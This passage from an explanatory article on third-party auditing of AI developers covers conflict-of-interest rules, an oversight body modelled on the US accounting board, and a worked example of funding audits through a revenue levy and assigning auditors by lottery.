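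Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits. A former employee may be loyal to old colleagues, and an auditor may hope for a job at the company. But former employees are among the few people who understand these systems, so Brundage and colleagues would let those who left recently do narrow technical work as subcontractors, without leading an audit. Lead auditors could not directly hold shares in the company they audit, and everyone else would disclose theirs. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, so a strict ban on shareholders might exclude many experts for years.

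Rotation does much less good if the company picks the next auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat.

### A body that inspects auditors

After the collapse of Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board, a nonprofit, sets standards for auditors of public companies, inspects samples of their work and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, supervises it. Public companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, and a company that refuses to pay faces legal action.

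Kalkar and colleagues use this fee as a model for their fund, but the fee pays only for the inspectors. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor, so the board makes a bad audit riskier for the auditor without removing its reason to please the client.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI. It would pay more than a government department to attract specialists. A government would approve its standards. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and it could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, to make it harder for one country to control the body. Many board members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

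Repeating an audit is the most valuable of these powers, because the records may look in order even if nobody ran the test properly. It would also be the hardest to use, because the developer would have to keep the same version of its model and give access to its systems a second time. The law would need to require both.

Brundage says AVERI intends to do some of this work through "soft pressure" until such a body exists. AVERI helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, whose other founding members include METR and SecureBio. AVERI would be judging organisations with which it writes standards, and it has no power to make them give it access to their records.

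### Ten audits and a levy

To estimate the size of a levy, suppose that five developers have combined annual revenue of $40 billion and that each needs two audits a year, one on biological risks and one on the behaviour of its AI agents. If each audit costs $2 million, the ten audits cost $20 million a year, which a levy of 0.05% of revenue would cover.

The fund should also check the auditors. Suppose it pays a second team to repeat two of the audits, for $4 million, and spends $1 million on administration. The total is now $25 million and the rate is 0.0625%.

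| Developer | Annual revenue | Levy at 0.0625% | Equal fee of $5 million, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | $12.5 million | 0.025% |
| B | $10 billion | $6.25 million | 0.05% |
| C | $6 billion | $3.75 million | 0.083% |
| D | $3 billion | $1.875 million | 0.167% |
| E | $1 billion | $0.625 million | 0.5% |

A levy on revenue charges small developers much less than an equal fee would. But developer A pays half the total cost, which gives it influence if membership is voluntary. If A left, the fund would have two fewer audits to pay for but would still need $21 million, and the other four developers would have to pay 0.105% of their revenue. That is a good reason to make the levy compulsory and to keep a reserve.

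Even if every audit cost $20 million, the levy would be only about 0.6% of revenue. Finding enough qualified people would be harder than raising the money.

Suppose five teams can audit the behaviour of AI agents, and each can do two audits a year. The fund needs only six of those ten audits, including one repeat, so an ordinary lottery works. Only three teams, P, Q and R, can assess biological risks. At two audits a year each, they have exactly enough time for five audits and one repeat.

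Suppose P has sold consulting services to A, and Q has audited A for the maximum three years. Only R is eligible to audit A, so the administrator has to assign R to A before drawing lots for the rest. Otherwise, R might draw B and C, and no eligible auditor would be left for A.

This works for the first round of audits, but the administrator can't arrange a proper repeat of A's audit. P has a conflict of interest, Q has reached its limit and R would be checking its own work. Everyone involved, including R, would know this in advance. The administrator could make an exception for Q, but Q might be reluctant to find a fault it had missed in earlier years. A government institute would be a better choice if it had the staff.

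Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their fund for training and for new auditors. In this example, with one more qualified team, A's auditor could be chosen by a real lottery, and another team would be available to repeat the audit. That would do more for independence than paying R a larger fee.
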